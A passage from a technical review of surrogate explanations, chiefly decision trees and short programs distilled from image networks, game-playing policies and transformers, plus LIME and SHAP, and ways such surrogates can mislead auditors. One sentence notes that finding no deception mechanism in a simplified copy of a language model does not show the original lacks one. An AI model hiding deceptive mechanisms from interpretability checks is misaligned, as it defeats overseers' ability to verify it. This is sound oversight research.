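Accuracy is then no longer the obstacle, but the tree leaves much of the computation unexplained. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (2020) objects that several earlier trees with neural networks in their nodes had lost the interpretability that makes trees attractive. In its own trees, each node compares the image with one learned visual prototype, which a reader can look at. *Extracting Interpretable Concept-Based Decision Trees from CNNs* (2019) instead tests for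 concepts represented in the layers of ResNet50, an image network. A shallow tree of this kind reached 91% on a small set of natural images, and going beyond ten levels added little.

In *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2024) used a tree to mimic only the second stage of the image network VGG16. The first stage, which they kept, turns a photograph into 8,192 numbers, and the second turns those numbers into a class. Each test in their oblique tree uses a small share of the 8,192 numbers. On 16 classes from ImageNet, the tree had 39 nodes and a test error of 7.90%, compared with 6.79% for the network.

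*Sparse Oblique Decision Trees* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, explains how training keeps the tests short. The algorithm improves the nodes of an existing tree instead of growing a new one. At each node, it finds which branch leads each training image to the right class, then fits a weighted sum to send the images down those branches. A penalty on the weights pushes most of them to zero. Even so, the 39-node tree used 1,366 features in 19 tests, an average of at least 72 per test. With a heavier penalty, the tree used only 408 features and had exactly one leaf per class, but its error rose to 9.56%.

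Hada and colleagues also intervened in the network to test whether the tree had identified features that matter to its predictions. When they switched off the 6,826 features that the tree did not use, VGG16 still gave nearly all images the same class. They could also make VGG16 assign almost every image to a class of their choice by manipulating about 200 features chosen from the tree's tests. These results are better evidence that the tree found features the network uses than a fidelity score is, because two models can agree without using the same features.

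The smaller tree grouped the classes largely by their surroundings. It placed killer whales and coral reefs near container ships, and put goldfish in a separate branch because the training photographs showed them in bowls. The network may therefore misclassify an eagle standing on a road. The tree does not explain how VGG16 computes the 8,192 features from the pixels.

Both kinds of test appear in *ReShap* (2026), which explains networks that play games. For LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, its trees compare position, velocity and angle with thresholds. For Atari video games, they compare 16 outputs of an image network, labelled F1 to F16. A test such as "F7 is above 0.3" is as short as "the craft is below a certain height", but readers cannot interpret it without knowing what F7 responds to. The published diagrams show only the top three levels of each tree, but the reported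 fidelity is for the full tree.

### Why copying a controller is harder

The networks that play games or steer robots compute a policy, a rule that selects an action in every state. A policy is harder to copy than a classifier because each action affects which state comes next. Suppose a tree matches the network in 99% of the states that the network reaches, and its mistakes are independent. The chance that the tree completes 200 steps without a mistake is 0.99^200, or about 13%. After a mistake, the tree may reach states that are missing from the recordings of the network, where the 99% no longer applies.

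An algorithm called DAgger addresses this by letting the tree act and recording the teacher's action for every state the tree reaches. VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced, also takes into account how much a mistake would cost:

1. Run the teacher several times and record each state with the teacher's action.
2. Draw a training sample from all recordings so far, choosing states more often when a mistake there could be costly.
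3. Train a tree on this sample with CART.
4. Run the new tree and record the states it reaches, each with the action the teacher would take.
5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times, then keep the tree that performs best in testing.

The weight of a state s in step 2 is

weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the total future reward if the teacher acts from s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the total if the first action is a and the teacher acts after that. The minimum is over all actions. In the video game Pong, a player moves a paddle to return a ball. While the ball is far away, a wrong move may lower the expected reward from 10 to 9.9, so the weight is 0.1. Just before the ball arrives, it may lower it from 10 to 9, and VIPER draws that state ten times as often.

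Bastani and colleagues use a constructed example to show that the number of mistakes a student policy makes in copying its teacher is a poor guide to how well it performs. The teacher walks left along a corridor and turns off at the correct point to collect the largest reward. A student that always walks left disagrees with the teacher at only one position, so its fidelity is nearly perfect, but it misses the turn and earns nothing, the worst possible result. Another student, which always walks right, disagrees almost everywhere but reaches a reward nearly as large at the other end.

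On Pong, the tree received seven numbers describing the ball and the paddle, including their positions and velocities. The teacher was a network that played from screen images, so the tree could not show how the network processes those images. The reward for each 21-round game is the number of rounds won minus the number lost. Both the teacher and the best VIPER tree averaged the maximum reward of 21.0.

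| Reward on Pong | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

Going from 20 to 21 made the VIPER tree six times larger. A tree with 769 nodes is too big to take in at a glance, but Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that software could verify. For a toy version of Pong, a 31-node tree played perfectly in trials, but a solver then found a starting position from which it loses because the paddle oscillates near the edge of the screen. The original network did not lose from this position. Adding one test to the tree by hand removed the fault, and the solver proved that no others remained.

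The size of the tree depends heavily on the task. A tree with one test and two leaves was enough for a perfect score at balancing a pole on a moving cart. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and earned a reward of 4,014, compared with 4,189 for its teacher.

### Tests on differences, and features that are missing

A Pong player often needs to know whether the ball is above or below the paddle, which depends on the difference between their heights. This poses the same diagonal boundary problem for an axis-aligned tree. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) therefore lets trees test the difference between any two features as well as single features. Its method, INTERPRETER, converts the resulting tree into a short Python program.

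With 64 nodes, these programs matched or beat their teachers on six of eight Atari games. Axis-aligned trees did not come close to the teachers even with many more nodes. A difference between two positions is a distance, so the richer test is no harder to read here. The method takes more computation, because the 172 features in the submarine game Seaquest have 14,706 pairwise differences. Removing features that never change left 54, with 1,431 differences.

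The same experiments cast doubt on VIPER's size advantage. On the original Atari version of Pong, trees of equal size scored about the same with and without extra weight on states where mistakes do the most harm. Kohler and colleagues suggest that this may be because of the tests on differences or because they limited the number of leaves instead of the depth. The tenfold size reduction in the table above may therefore depend on the tests and on how the algorithm limits the tree.

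On Tennis and on two simulated walking robots, Hopper and Walker2d, no tree with up to 64 nodes matched its teacher. For Tennis, extracting a separate 32-node program for each side of the net the player can be on worked better than extracting one 64-node program. But no tree can make up for a missing feature. If the features for Seaquest omit the oxygen level, the tree cannot make the submarine surface in time for air, and if the features for Ms. Pac-Man omit the walls, the tree cannot steer her through the maze.

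Because the tests have plain meanings, a person can also edit the program. Seaquest's reward does not encourage the player to bring rescued divers to the surface, and the extracted program did so in only 18.6% of runs. Adding one line at the top to send the submarine up once it has a diver on board raised that figure to 98.5%.

### Forty thousand small policies

Neither VIPER nor INTERPRETER was designed to find out which kind of model is best for copying a policy. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, compared four kinds: weighted sums of the features (linear policies), axis-aligned trees, oblique trees, and small neural networks with two layers of 2 to 16 units. The trees came in five sizes from 4 to 128 nodes. The study extracted about 40,000 policies for 16 tasks:

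- eight classic control problems, such as balancing a pole (about 35,000 policies)
- four simulated robots (about 5,000)
- four Atari games in which the policy receives the positions of objects instead of pixels (about 400)

The study estimates readability from the time a policy takes to compute one action, which represents the effort of following a single decision, and from its length in bytes, which represents the effort of reading the whole policy. Both measurements depend on how the program is written, since a fast library for matrix arithmetic can make a large network look simple. The study therefore "unfolds" every policy into plain Python, with each multiplication and comparison written out. Without this step, small and large policies of the same kind took almost the same time to compute an action.

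On the classic problems, the copies almost always matched their teachers, and small networks earned the highest rewards, perhaps partly because their teachers were also networks. Trees did best on the Atari games, but the evidence there is much weaker, with 400 policies for four games rather than 35,000. On the robots and the Atari games, the average copy fell short of its teacher. Some simple policies solved Pong (20 features) and half-cheetah (17), but none solved Seaquest, which has 180 features in this version.

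Which kind of policy is most readable depends on how readability is measured. Trees were faster to follow for one decision, while networks could be shorter to read in full than trees with a similar number of parameters. This matches Lipton's argument that a compact network can be more transparent than a deep tree. The policy with the best trade-off between reward and readability also varied by task, with a small network best for LunarLander and a tree best for Pong.

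Time and length do not measure whether the tests mean anything to the reader. Comparing F7 with a threshold takes as long to compute as comparing heights. Meaningful tests also do not guarantee that a reader can understand a large tree. In the multi-agent controllers of *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, 18% of the tests concern the distance to the nearest target and 9% the distance to the boundary, but even the smaller version of each tree has about 1,800 tests.

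Larger trees have not closed the gap on the robot tasks. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, allowed up to 1,024 leaves. Their trees came close to the teacher on most simple tasks, but earned 5,023 against the teacher's 8,898 on half-cheetah and 1,815 against 3,917 on Walker2d. Whether a tree matches its teacher also depends on how well the teacher performs. The half-cheetah tree fell far short of its teacher but earned more than the network that VIPER's tree nearly equalled, although the two studies may have used different versions of the task.

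Pruning made the trees smaller, but its effect on reward was uneven. In a version of LunarLander with continuous controls, a tree with 1,024 leaves achieved 90% of the teacher's reward, one with 121 leaves 52%, and one with 32 leaves 78%. Rewards varied so much between runs that small differences mean little, but the 32-leaf result shows that a much smaller tree can keep most of the performance.

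A tree can even outperform the network it copies. The 100-leaf tree in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* matched its teacher network's preferred action in 78.3% of test situations. It kept the simulated grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 runs, compared with 37 for the teacher. The teacher's training was incomplete and it chose actions partly at random, while the tree always takes the same action in the same state. The tree's behavior is also mostly simple, since one leaf near the root covers 89.6% of the training samples and recommends one switching action. The tree is the better controller, but in more than a fifth of test situations it does not explain what the teacher would do.

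### Trees and short programs from transformers

Transformers, the type of network behind language models, process sequences of symbols, so choosing tests is also a problem for text. One option is to describe the text with features that people can observe, as *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) does for a transformer that grades essays. Its surrogates explain 81% to 95% of the variance in the transformer's scores. Random forests reproduced the scores better than short weighted sums but are harder to read.

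*Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026) extracts a tree from a language model that supervises an automated system. People wrote the tests in advance, as thresholds on the evidence the language model receives. The rules begin with few tests, and whenever the language model contradicts a rule, the method adds a test on the first feature that distinguishes the two cases. A rule replaces the language model only after the model has confirmed it in more than one episode. The language model still decides all other cases, so the tree covers only part of the system's behaviour.

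*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) extracts short programs instead of trees. RASP is a family of programming languages whose operations mirror those of a transformer, such as collecting information from selected positions in the sequence. The method needs the network's weights, not just query access. It first translates the transformer into an equivalent program, provided that a fixed linear operation can replace the rescaling step in each layer. This initial program is very long because every route that information can take through the layers becomes a separate variable. One four-layer transformer became 16,201,616 lines.

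The method then removes lines, checking whether the output changes, and replaces learned tables of numbers with simple operations such as "select the previous position". Three of the 16 million lines were enough to find the most frequent character in a string. They compute each character's share of the string and output the character with the largest share. When there are only two possible characters, this task is the majority rule, for which an exact axis-aligned tree over 21 features needs at least 705,432 leaves.

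Huang and colleagues count an extraction as successful if, on at least 90% of strings, the program makes the same prediction as the transformer at every position that counted in training. They trained small transformers on strings of up to about 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. On eight algorithmic tasks, such as copying and sorting, some transformers also handled the longer strings, and extraction succeeded for these. Transformers also handled longer strings for 14 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, and extraction succeeded for nine of these languages. It failed on all six tasks where the transformers could not handle longer strings.

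These models had at most four layers, and each learned a single task. Huang and colleagues have not applied the method to language models. They think a short program is unlikely to express a whole language model, because its training data are so varied. They consider short programs for individual tasks more plausible, since language models are known to contain "induction heads", which work like the program they extracted for copying a string.

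## When the tree agrees with the black box but hides how it decides

A fidelity threshold, such as the 90% that Huang and colleagues required, limits how often the tree disagrees with the black box, but not on which cases. The disagreements may be scattered at random or all concern one small group of people.

### A group that the network always refuses

Suppose 10,000 people apply for a loan and 200 of them hold a foreign passport. The lender's network refuses all 200. For everyone else, its outputs match the four-leaf tree on late payments, income and debt. Suppose also that all 200 meet the tree's conditions for approval. The tree is then right about the network for 98% of applicants and wrong for the other 2%:

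fidelity = 0.98 × 100% + 0.02 × 0% = 98%.

Someone who reads the tree would conclude that passports play no part in the decision.

Computing fidelity separately for approvals and refusals barely helps. If the network approves 6,000 people and refuses 4,000, the tree matches all of the approvals and 3,800 of the refusals, so its fidelity is 100% and 95%. Allowing a larger tree may not help either, because TREPAN stops splitting a leaf once it is at least 95% pure. The network agrees with 96.8% of the tree's 6,200 approvals, so TREPAN could finish without ever testing the passport.

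If a tree has overall fidelity F and a group makes up a share g of the inputs, fidelity within the group can be as low as 1 − (1 − F)/g. With an overall fidelity of 98%, the minimum is 96% for a group that makes up half of the applicants, 80% for one that makes up 10%, and zero for one that makes up 2%.

### Fidelity by group and region in practice

Uneven fidelity also occurs unintentionally. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* reports an experiment with simple surrogates that each copied a neural network around one point near its decision boundary. The mean squared difference between the surrogate's probability and the network's was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood, but 0.1094 close to the point the surrogate was meant to explain. These surrogates covered only small regions, but a global tree's fidelity score is also a weighted average.

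*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured the fidelity of sparse decision trees separately for groups defined by sex or race. The table gives the results, in percentage points, for trees that copied neural networks.

| What the network predicts | Groups | Worst group's shortfall from average fidelity | Mean difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
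| Income above $50,000 | sex | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| Passing the bar exam | race (five groups) | 11.5 | 7.4 |
| Death in intensive care | sex | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Reoffending | race (two groups) | 0.9 | 2.3 |

The gaps were small on three of the data sets and large on the fourth. The group with the lowest fidelity was not always the smallest. When Balagopalan and colleagues retrained the trees on equal numbers from each group, the gaps on most data sets did not shrink significantly. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, compared six explanation methods on three data sets and found some more prone to such disparities than others.

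These gaps matter to anyone who uses a surrogate to judge whether a black box is fair. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the tree misstates the difference in approval rates between two groups by exactly the difference between the groups' mean signed errors. An error counts as +1 if the tree approves someone the black box refuses, and as −1 in the opposite case. In the loan example, the mean signed error is 1 for foreign passport holders and 0 for everyone else. The network approves none of the passport holders and 61% of the others, while the tree approves all of the passport holders and 61% of the others. The tree therefore shows a 39-point gap in favour of passport holders, when the network has a 61-point gap against them.

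A tree can match the black box equally often in two groups and still misstate the gap between their approval rates, because its errors can go in opposite directions. Suppose the tree matches the black box on 95% of each group, but all its errors are wrong approvals in one group and wrong refusals in the other. The tree's approval gap then differs from the black box's by ten percentage points.

### A decisive test at the bottom of the tree

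A tree can match the black box on every input and still mislead people who read only its upper levels. *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI* (Wilhelm and Zweig, 2024) describes an imaginary bank whose customers are elves and ogres. The bank's black box approves elves who meet every other condition, such as a sufficient salary, and never approves ogres. A regulator requires the bank to provide a surrogate tree, grown with CART and the Gini index, and limits the number of levels so that customers can read it.

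Wilhelm and Zweig prove that a malicious bank can push the test for species as far down the tree as it wants, even to the last level. In some cases the bank can do this even if the regulator chooses the sample of customers. Wilhelm and Zweig had expected the tree to test species on one of its first levels, since being an ogre is enough for a refusal.

When several conditions must all hold, a tree can test them in any order without changing its outputs, and the bank can exploit this. The order CART chooses depends on the make-up of the sample, not on how much each feature matters to the black box.

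People often judge a feature's importance by how early the tree tests it and how many cases the test decides. Species looks unimportant here by both standards. A reader of the top levels would conclude that the bank lends according to salary and similar criteria, and that species matters in a few cases at most. If the limit on levels cuts off the last test, the explanation won't mention species at all.

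The shortened tree can still have high fidelity. Suppose 20% of customers are ogres, and 10% of customers meet all the other conditions, whether or not they are ogres. The shortened tree approves everyone in that 10%, but the black box refuses the ogres among them, who make up 2% of all customers. Fidelity is again 98%, even though the group that never gets a loan is now a fifth of all customers. Even among ogres, fidelity is 90%, because the tree refuses the other 90% of them for failing other conditions.

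Weaker discrimination is easier to miss. Wilhelm and Zweig also consider a bank that approves everyone with a high salary, nobody with a low one, and only elves with a medium one. They assume equal numbers of elves and ogres with the same distribution of salaries. If up to half of the customers have medium salaries, the tree still tests salary first, so half of all ogres may be refused solely because of their species without species appearing at the root. Poor training data could produce such a model even if the bank didn't intend to discriminate.

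These theorems cover a toy case with statistically independent features and a black box with very simple rules. Wilhelm and Zweig leave correlated features to later research. But there is also experimental evidence that surrogates can look fairer than the models they copy. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) found that such surrogates can keep high fidelity on people outside the sample used to build them, so measuring overall fidelity on a fresh sample does not expose them.

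### The same outputs from different features

A tree can have perfect fidelity to a black box on real inputs and still use different features. Suppose everyone in one district belongs to a certain ethnic group, and nobody elsewhere does. A black box that tests ethnicity and a tree that tests the district then give the same output for every real applicant. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) construct a case of this kind, with two perfectly correlated features, to prove that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still be misleading.

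They also tested whether such explanations mislead people. The participants were 41 law students with at least some familiarity with bail decisions. Using data on about 32,000 defendants, the researchers built a model that predicts whether a defendant released on bail will flee or commit another crime. The model used race and gender but not previous jail terms or missed court dates, the two features that the participants considered most relevant. Because the model was a readable set of rules, the researchers could show some participants the model itself and others just explanations of it. Each version had only about ten readers. The researchers asked each participant whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

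| What participants saw | Fidelity | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these four features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with jail terms and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

All the explanations described the same model with almost the same fidelity. Trust depended on whether race and gender appeared in them, as the participants' comments confirmed. The researchers had warned participants that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. The exact percentages are uncertain with groups this small, but the difference between roughly 10% and 70% or more is too large to dismiss.

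Large models can also agree on outputs while depending on different parts of the input. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) examine whether researchers can learn about a closed language model by studying an open one. They gave eleven language models yes/no questions about short texts, then removed one sentence at a time and recorded how much each model's confidence in "yes" changed. For a typical pair of models, the squared correlation was 0.718 between their original answers but only 0.451 between their changes in confidence. Part of the agreement on answers arises because both models are often right. For one pair, the squared correlation between answers was 0.66 across all questions, but 0.42 and 0.35 when questions with different correct answers were analyzed separately.

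### A close copy can lose the network's advantage

People sometimes extract a simple model to find out what a network has learned that simpler methods miss. High fidelity does not guarantee that the copy contains this. Eshbaugh, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, studies the question with networks that predict numbers and surrogates that are weighted sums of the features. For a network f and its best linear surrogate g, he defines the linearity score

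λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x)).

This is the surrogate's R² against the network's outputs, so a score near 0 means the surrogate does no better than always predicting the network's average output.

Eshbaugh first trained a network on the curve y = x·sin(x) between −4 and 4, with some noise added. The network reached an R² of 0.98 against the true values. Its linearity score was −0.01, as expected for a curve that no straight line fits. On a data set of medical insurance costs, the score was 0.92, so the surrogate closely matched the network.

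| Model of insurance costs | R² against the true costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on the true costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate trained on the network's outputs | 0.67 |

The network explains nine percentage points more of the variance than the linear model does. The surrogate reproduces 92% of the variance in the network's outputs, yet it predicts worse than the ordinary linear model. It is unsurprising that the surrogate does not predict better, because no linear model can have a smaller squared error on the data used for fitting than the one fitted to the true outcomes. But the gap of 0.11 suggests that the surrogate copied systematic errors from the network.

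The third experiment used California house prices. Eshbaugh trained the models on the middle 80% of the income range and also tested them on the tails. The linearity score was about 0.65 both within the training range and for the highest incomes. Within the training range, the network's typical error was 0.519, and the surrogate's was 0.199 larger. For the highest incomes, the network's error rose to 0.927, and the surrogate's was 0.086 smaller. The surrogate was therefore much less accurate than the network in one region and more accurate in the other, although its fidelity was about the same in both.

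Eshbaugh did not test trees, so his figures do not apply to them, although the distinction between matching a network and matching the truth applies to every kind of surrogate. A linear surrogate cannot fit a curve however much data it gets, while a tree can approximate one by adding leaves. A tree with sixteen leaves of equal width reproduces about 94% of the variance of x·sin(x); the linear surrogate reproduced none. Trees are worse at approximating other functions, such as smooth sums of many features, which linear models capture easily.

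Craven and Shavlik's extracted trees beat trees trained directly on the data, but they kept only part of the network's advantage over those trees. They kept 80% of it for heart disease but only 29% for protein coding, even though the extracted tree agreed with the network on 92.4% of the protein-coding test examples.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A surrogate fitted to familiar inputs may behave differently from the black box on new ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using small transformers that predict closing brackets. The training strings used 20 types of bracket, nested at most ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. It does this through attention, which compares a list of numbers for the current position (the query)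 with a list for each earlier position (the keys) and takes most of its information from the best matches.

Friedman and colleagues simplified only the keys and queries in the network's second layer. With these reduced to as few as four dimensions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On longer or unfamiliar patterns, the original still predicted almost perfectly, but the simplified version often differed from it. The simplification seems to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, and lost finer details that the original needed for new patterns.

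A simplification can also make the original model look better than it is. Another simplification gave all the attention to the best match. It was faithful on every test except strings nested more deeply than those in training, where it did slightly better than the original. Someone who studied this simplification would have overestimated how well the original handles such strings.

Larger transformers trained on Java code gave similar results. The simplified versions matched the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but nesting the Java code more deeply did not reduce agreement. The gap between languages was widest for tasks that require exact copying. Simplifying one attention component reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages.

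These models were small, and Friedman and colleagues changed one component at a time. But a simplified transformer still shares most of its computation with the original. An extracted tree shares only the network's outputs on the sampled inputs, so there is even less reason to expect the two to match elsewhere. A tree also gives the same output for all values beyond its last threshold. If the sample contains no income above 10,000, the tree treats an income of 100,000 just like one of 10,000, even if the network doesn't.

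Later work by Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, shows that a model's answers on familiar data may reveal little about how it decides. They trained 270 transformers to judge strings of brackets, using data on which two rules always gave the same answer. One rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires proper nesting. All the transformers reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On strings where the rules disagree, such as a closing bracket followed by an opening one, some transformers followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule. A third cluster looked only at the first symbol, a shortcut it did not use on familiar strings.

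A surrogate that only counts brackets would therefore have at least 99% fidelity to every one of these models on familiar data, but it would disagree with the nesting models almost every time on the new strings. Li and colleagues could usually predict which models would follow the nesting rule from their attention patterns on familiar strings. Some of the attention components that predicted nesting worked against it, so they indicated the rule without causing it. Someone with only query access could not see these patterns, because reading them requires access to the network's internals.

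Methods that extract part of a network have the same weakness, but recent work has reduced it. *Certified Circuits* (2026) examines small subnetworks that reproduce one behaviour, such as recognising crocodiles. A subnetwork found using photographs of crocodiles on land may fail on crocodiles in water. Keeping only components that remain stable when the set of examples changes improved accuracy on such unfamiliar images by up to 56%.

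### Using a surrogate for leads, and checking it

A developer looking for faults can tolerate these failures more easily than an auditor who has to certify a model. If an extracted tree tests nationality, the developer can send the network two applications that differ only in nationality and compare the outputs. The tree is useful for this even if it is wrong about much else. But if the tree does not test nationality, the auditor still does not know whether the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of AI models, makes the same point about simplified copies of language models. Researchers who find no mechanism for deception in the copy cannot conclude that the original has none.

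The best case for surrogates is that they suggest hypotheses, which people then test on the black box itself. Disagreement between the surrogate and the black box is a separate failure that calls for its own check, so people also need to measure where it occurs to know how far to trust the surrogate in the meantime.

| Failure | Check that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| The disagreements fall on one group | Fidelity for each group, with the direction of the errors |
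| A decisive test is deep in the tree or missing | The black box's own approval rate for each group |
| The tree uses a correlated feature instead of the real one | The black box's outputs when only one of the two features changes |
| The copy loses the network's advantage | Accuracy of the network, the copy and a simple model trained on the true outcomes, on the same cases |
| The copy fails on new inputs | Fidelity on inputs deliberately chosen from outside the training range |

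Wilhelm and Zweig recommend the second check for their imaginary bank. It exposes the bank immediately because the approval rate for ogres is zero. With milder discrimination, the result is harder to interpret because approval rates may also differ due to income or debts. Changing only the species on an application isolates the direct effect of species, but it would miss a bank that refuses ogres by testing for a district where only ogres live. The approval rates would still show that difference, so an auditor needs both checks.

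Small groups require deliberate sampling. A random test set of 1,000 applicants contains about 20 members of a 2% group. Even if the tree matches the network on all 20, the true disagreement rate in the group could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 5% requires 59 members with no mismatches, or nearly 3,000 applicants if the auditor samples at random. An auditor who can query the network and has records of group members can test 59 of them directly. Combinations of groups are harder to test, and Balagopalan and colleagues did not examine any because their samples were too small.

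The auditor may also not know which group to check. In that case, the auditor can train a second tree to predict where the first one disagrees with the network. In the loan example, every disagreement concerns a foreign passport holder, so a single test on the passport separates the disagreements perfectly. This works only if the data records which passport each person holds and the sample includes enough foreign passport holders.

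Looking at groups separately may also change what people conclude, though the evidence is limited. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other participants explore the bail model interactively, for instance by asking how it treats defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted it. If they had been as likely to trust the model as the people who saw the explanation without any of the four features, the probability of one or fewer trusting it would have been about 1%.

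## Explaining one prediction at a time instead of the whole model

A woman whose loan application was rejected by the network wants to know about her own case and does not need a tree that covers every possible applicant. An explanation that has to match the black box only on applicants similar to her can be much smaller, because even a complicated boundary may look simple in a small region. Such local explanations are the usual alternative when a faithful global tree would be too large to read.

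### How LIME approximates a model near one input

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, trains a surrogate around a single input. Ribeiro and colleagues, who developed it, define the explanation of a black box f at an input x as

explanation(x) = the model g in G that minimises L(f, g, Π_x) + Ω(g).

G is a family of readable models, such as short weighted sums or small trees. Π_x measures how close other inputs are to x. L measures how badly g matches f, giving the most weight to the inputs closest to x. Ω penalizes complexity, such as the number of features g uses.

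LIME estimates L by sampling. It generates variations of x, records the black box's output for each, weights each variation by its closeness to x, and fits g to the weighted sample. The features in g can differ from those the black box uses. For example, a network may turn a sentence into a long list of numbers, while LIME describes the sentence by the words it contains and creates variations by deleting some of them.

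Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "This is not bad." and two models that predict whether a text is positive. One gives each word a fixed weight, and the other is an LSTM, a neural network for sequences. LIME explains both with a bar chart of word weights. For the LSTM, "not" and "bad" both get positive weights, because only the two words together make the sentence positive.

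A small calculation shows how this happens. Suppose the network outputs 1 when both words are present and 0 otherwise, and LIME gives equal weight to all four combinations. The best-fitting weighted sum is then

−0.25 + 0.5 × (1 if "not" is present) + 0.5 × (1 if "bad" is present).

The weight on "bad" is correct for this sentence, since deleting the word makes the network's output less positive. But it would be a very inaccurate description of how the network treats "bad" in other sentences. A flexible model can use the same feature in different ways depending on the other features, so local explanations may be inconsistent with one another, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge.

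### Credit, rules and alternatives

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, divides the credit for an output among the features. It starts from the model's average output and fixes the features one at a time at their values in x, while the others vary as they do in the population. Each feature's SHAP value is the change it causes, averaged over all orders. In the "not bad" example, suppose each word is present half the time, so the average output is 0.25. Fixing "not" raises the average by 0.25 to 0.5, and then fixing "bad" raises it by 0.5 to 1. In the reverse order the gains swap, so each word has a SHAP value of 0.375, the average of 0.25 and 0.5. The two SHAP values add up to 0.75, the difference between the output and the average output.

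LIME's designers introduced anchors in 2018. An anchor is a rule that x satisfies, such as "income below 3,000 and debt payments above 500". Its precision is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same output as x, and its coverage is the share of all inputs that satisfy the rule. A counterfactual explanation is an input that gets a different output from x, for example the same application with debt payments of 500 instead of 700. Ideally it is the closest such input to x, but search programs usually can't guarantee this.

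### Simplicity, fidelity and the region covered

A global surrogate trades fidelity against simplicity. Poyiadzi and colleagues add a third quantity, the size of the region that the surrogate covers. A smaller region allows a simpler surrogate with the same fidelity, or a more faithful one that is just as simple. But the explanation then applies to fewer inputs, and an explanation that holds only in a tiny region is of little use.

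The size of the region can also change what the explanation implies. Poyiadzi and colleagues fitted weighted sums to a neural network with two features, in circles of different sizes around one input. The first feature's weight was positive in the largest circle and negative in smaller ones. Neither sign is a mistake, so the researchers suggest examining a range of sizes instead of just one.

*ReasonX* compares global and local surrogate trees on five data sets, four of them about credit. Each tree has at most three levels of tests, and each rule is a path through a tree. A contrastive rule gives conditions under which the tree's output would be different.

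| Data set | Fidelity, global tree | Fidelity, local trees | Conditions per rule, global | Conditions per rule, local | Inputs with a contrastive rule, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 92.1% | 94.6% | 2.98 | 1.27 | 100% |
| South German Credit | 76.7% | 95.2% | 2.93 | 2.03 | 65% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 98.3% | 87.4% | 2.97 | 2.93 | 100% |
| Default Credit Card Clients | 92.1% | 99.4% | 3.00 | 2.56 | 96% |
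| Australian Credit Approval | 90.5% | 99.1% | 2.28 | 1.64 | 80% |

Local trees had shorter rules on all five data sets and were more faithful on all but Give Me Some Credit. This exception may be because the local and global scores cover different inputs. A global score includes the many applicants far from the decision boundary, whom almost any tree gets right, while a local score can consist mostly of difficult cases.

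The last column shows how a local tree can have high fidelity but explain little. On South German Credit, the local trees matched the black box on 95.2% of inputs but offered no contrastive rule for 35% of applicants. *ReasonX* attributes the missing rules to neighbourhoods too narrow to reach the decision boundary. If the black box rejects everyone in the neighbourhood, a tree with a single leaf matches it perfectly but can't show the applicant what would have changed the decision.

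Where a small global tree fits well, its paths can also compete with rules found for one input at a time. On Adult Income, anchors with a target precision of 95% reached 93.0% and covered 17% of inputs. Paths through a three-level global tree reached 97.9% precision and covered 69%. However, *ReasonX* returned a path for only 70 of the 100 people tested, because it withholds a path when the tree's confidence is too low. The anchor method returned a rule for everyone. The two averages therefore cover different groups of people, and the tree's average probably leaves out the hardest cases.

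### Better samples and better surrogates

LIME is meant to approximate the model near the input being explained, but its standard sampling for tabular data draws inputs from the whole range of the data and relies on weights to favour the closest ones. With 13 independent, normally distributed features, only about four draws in a million fall within half a standard deviation of an average input on every feature, so the sample may contain no close neighbours, and weighting cannot make up for their absence.

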